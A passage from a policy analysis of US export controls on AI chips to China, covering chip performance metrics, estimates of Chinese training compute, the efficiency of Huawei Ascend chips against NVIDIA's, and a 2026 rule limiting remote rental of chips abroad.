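| Memory bandwidth | limits inference and small operations | a condition for case-by-case review, plus a control on high-bandwidth memory |
| Link speed | determines how long chips exchange data | limited in 2022, dropped in 2023, reported by exporters since January 2026 |
| Reliability | lowers the share of time spent training | no limit |
| Training software | raises or lowers MFU | no limit on ordinary training software |

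Memory is the strongest reason to look beyond TPP. The H20 complies with the 2023 limits but should still outperform an H100 at inference when generating only a few answers at once. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, so a chip that is poor at ordinary training can still help to develop a model. Controlling high-bandwidth memory goes further than limiting finished chips because it also makes it harder for Chinese companies to build their own fast accelerators.

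DeepSeek and Meta's training runs provide something like a natural experiment on **link speed**. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower links, at about the same MFU as Meta reached on full-speed H100s. The slow links required extra engineering work and may have reduced model quality, but they did not prevent an efficient run. This evidence comes from one company with about 2,000 chips, so it does not rule out a larger effect on bigger clusters.

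The export rules do not cover **reliability**, but this omission may matter less than it seems. In the example of a 12,000-GPU job with slow checkpoints, nearly tripling the failure rate lowered ETTR from 0.84 to 0.74, a loss of 12%. The effect is more serious when chips fail so often that a run never finishes, as DeepSeek reportedly found when it tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2023, BIS made exceptions for legal exports to help companies with repairs and replacement parts, but owners of smuggled chips presumably cannot use these exceptions.

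Software can make a larger difference, and US export rules can do little about it. Huawei's engineers raised the throughput of each Ascend chip about 1.6-fold when they tuned the training of Pangu Ultra MoE. Much of the leading training software is open source, so developers anywhere can download it.

### An estimate based on electricity

Nobody outside China has a full count of the chips there. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached the country, according to a short summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Turning this into training compute takes several steps:

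1. Power per chip: xAI's Colossus 1 had about 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, or 1.36 kilowatts per GPU, including servers and cooling.
2. Number of chips: 1.5 gigawatts / 1.36 kilowatts = about 1.1 million.
3. Peak throughput: if all of them were H100s, 1.1 million × 989 teraFLOP/s = 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
4. Most they could do in 90 days: 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
5. Usable compute: this maximum, multiplied by utilisation and by the share of chips used for training.

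The table shows the result for three levels of utilisation. For comparison, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Utilisation | All chips train one model | A quarter of the chips do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ |

With a quarter of the chips, the conclusion depends on utilisation. A developer would need about 24% to match Grok 4's training compute in three months. At 40%, it could train a considerably larger model, but at 10%, the chips would deliver less than half the compute Grok 4 needed.

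The other steps are just as uncertain. If SemiAnalysis counted only the power the chips themselves draw, about 700 watts for an H100, there would be 2.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a stock made up mainly of Blackwell GPUs would have a higher peak. The chips belong to many owners, and probably no single company could use a quarter of them for one run. The figure also leaves out Chinese accelerators and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

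Utilisation affects a comparison of usable compute in China and the United States only if it differs between them. If both countries run their chips at 20% utilisation, the ratio of usable compute equals the ratio of peak throughput. A common mistake would be to apply 40%, which is typical of a well-tuned run, to American chips and a fleet average to Chinese ones. American fleets also have low averages, such as 17% for language-model training at NVIDIA and the 11% reported for xAI.

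### Do the controls bite harder than chip counts suggest?

If Chinese companies replace NVIDIA's chips with domestic ones and use them less efficiently, they lose more usable computing power than a comparison of the chips' peak performance would show. Huawei's training results allow a rough test of this.

An Ascend 910C has 79% of an H100's peak 16-bit throughput, so 100,000 of them would equal 79,000 H100s by that measure. The table compares this figure with two estimates based on training runs. Both assume that a 910C, which contains two dies, does twice as much work as one of the chips Huawei used to train its Pangu models.

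| Basis of comparison | H100s equivalent to 100,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|
| Peak throughput | 79,000 |
| Dense models: Pangu Ultra and Llama 3 405B | 91,000 |
| Mixture-of-experts models: Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3 | 31,000 |

The claim is well supported for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest recent models, DeepSeek's among them. Each of Huawei's chips processed about 240 tokens per second, so a 910C, which combines two, would process about 480, compared with 1,540 for each of DeepSeek's H800s. A count based on peak throughput would overstate the value of the Chinese chips by a factor of about two and a half.

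The claim does not hold for dense models. Pangu Ultra reached an MFU of 52%, compared with 41% for Llama 3, so a count based on peak performance would slightly understate what the chips used to train Pangu Ultra can do.

Neither comparison is precise. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and Huawei may have trained on longer texts. The dense estimate also depends on an assumed peak performance for Huawei's chips. The Pangu results date from early 2025, and better software may have narrowed the gap since. But Huawei tuned these runs itself and chose to publish them, so an ordinary customer would probably get less from the same chips.

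The argument also does not apply to NVIDIA chips that reach China, given how efficiently DeepSeek used its H800s. A smuggled H100 is about as useful for training there as in the United States, as long as its owner can keep it running and connect it to enough others.

### Do the controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

The opposing argument is that scarcity forces developers to use their hardware more efficiently, which weakens the controls. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, whose engineers attribute several of their design choices to the H800's slow links.

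Raising MFU can improve efficiency only up to a limit. A developer who raises MFU from 40% to 60% gets 1.5 times as much computation from the same chips, but MFU cannot exceed 100% when it is measured correctly. Even at 100%, an H20 would do only as much arithmetic as an H100 at 15%. Better utilisation can make up for slower links between chips, but not for a peak arithmetic rate that is several times lower.

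Developers can also use less arithmetic to train a model of the same quality, and this approach has no obvious ceiling. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, about a twelfth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. If export controls led to such savings, the savings would far exceed those from any gain in MFU.

Export controls probably explain little of DeepSeek's saving in training compute. Most of the saving came from using a mixture of experts, which developers with unrestricted access to chips also use. Reflection, an American company, trained its Beam model with about as many FLOP as DeepSeek used. Every developer has a reason to cut costs, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s.

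Efficient methods also spread. DeepSeek published its own, and an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. If both sides become twice as efficient, the ratio of their usable computing power stays the same. Shared improvements therefore do little to undermine the controls if the aim is to keep the United States ahead. But if the aim is to keep China from reaching a particular capability, such as a model that could help design weapons, every improvement brings China closer to it with the chips it already has.

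Chinese developers still say they are short of computing power, as MiniMax's founder did in December 2026. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency has made up for the export controls, though developers would want more chips even without the controls.

### Limits on cluster size and networking

Large training runs need thousands of chips working together, so limiting clusters seems to address the government's concern more directly than limiting single chips. The 2022 rule included a cluster limit, requiring licences for items destined for a Chinese "supercomputer", which KPMG describes as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres).

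This definition fits scientific computing better than AI. An H100 does about 67 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, so roughly 1,500 of them reach the 64-bit limit. But AI training mainly uses 16-bit and shorter numbers, so a chipmaker can remove most of a chip's 64-bit circuits without making it worse at training. If the H800 matches the H100 in 32-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have reached only about 137 petaFLOP/s in that format. An operator could also avoid meeting the definition by spreading the same machines over a larger hall.

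BIS has not applied the controls to ordinary networking equipment. When a company asked in 2023 about components for routers and switches, BIS replied that it had not intended to cover telecommunications equipment. A router or switch would be exempt even if it met the performance limits for computers.

The evidence that restricting network equipment would hold back Chinese developers is weak. The argument for restrictions is that a large cluster with a slow network wastes much of its peak throughput. But Huawei reached 52% MFU with links between servers that were half as fast as DeepSeek's. On the MT-3000 supercomputer, with links more than ten times slower than DeepSeek's, weak-scaling efficiency was still 97% because each step took almost 150 seconds. Huawei is also one of the world's largest makers of network equipment, so China depends less on foreign suppliers for switches than for accelerators.

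Network restrictions would probably have the greatest effect on mixture-of-experts training and very large runs, where data exchanges are hardest to overlap with computation. Methods that exchange data less often, such as DiLoCo, would reduce the effect further if they work at that scale.

### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other countries instead of importing them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through "data centers in third countries", according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American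 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit also applies if someone changes the use of the chips after the sale. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

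The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days with 2,048 H800s. At the same efficiency, a similar run on 758 chips would take about 146 days, so a Chinese company could train a model of that size abroad without crossing the limit. A run as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take four years at 40% utilisation and eight at 20%.

With newer chips, the peak computing power allowed under the limit depends more on the number format. Twelve million TPP allows only 85 Rubin GPUs, little more than one rack. In 8-bit arithmetic, these have about the same peak as the 758 H100s, but in 16-bit arithmetic they have less than half the H100s' peak, so a company that still trains in 16 bits would do better to rent the older chips.

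TPP also measures capacity at a given moment rather than the total amount of computing. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 25 times as many chip-hours as one that rents 10,000 for a day, but only the short rental exceeds 12 million TPP.

Companies might try to stay under the limit by renting from several data centres. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" sites, which Morrison Foerster describes as those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites used together for ordinary training would probably count. It is less clear whether the definition covers unrelated data centres that exchange a small amount of data every few dozen steps, as in DiLoCo. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up sites to be major subjects in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

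Renting chips has one advantage for the United States over selling them, because a cloud company can see roughly how much a customer uses and can cut off access, while an exported chip keeps working whatever its owner does with it. If Chinese developers respond to the rule by buying more Huawei chips, American companies lose both the business and that visibility. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and keep using foreign data centres for inference.
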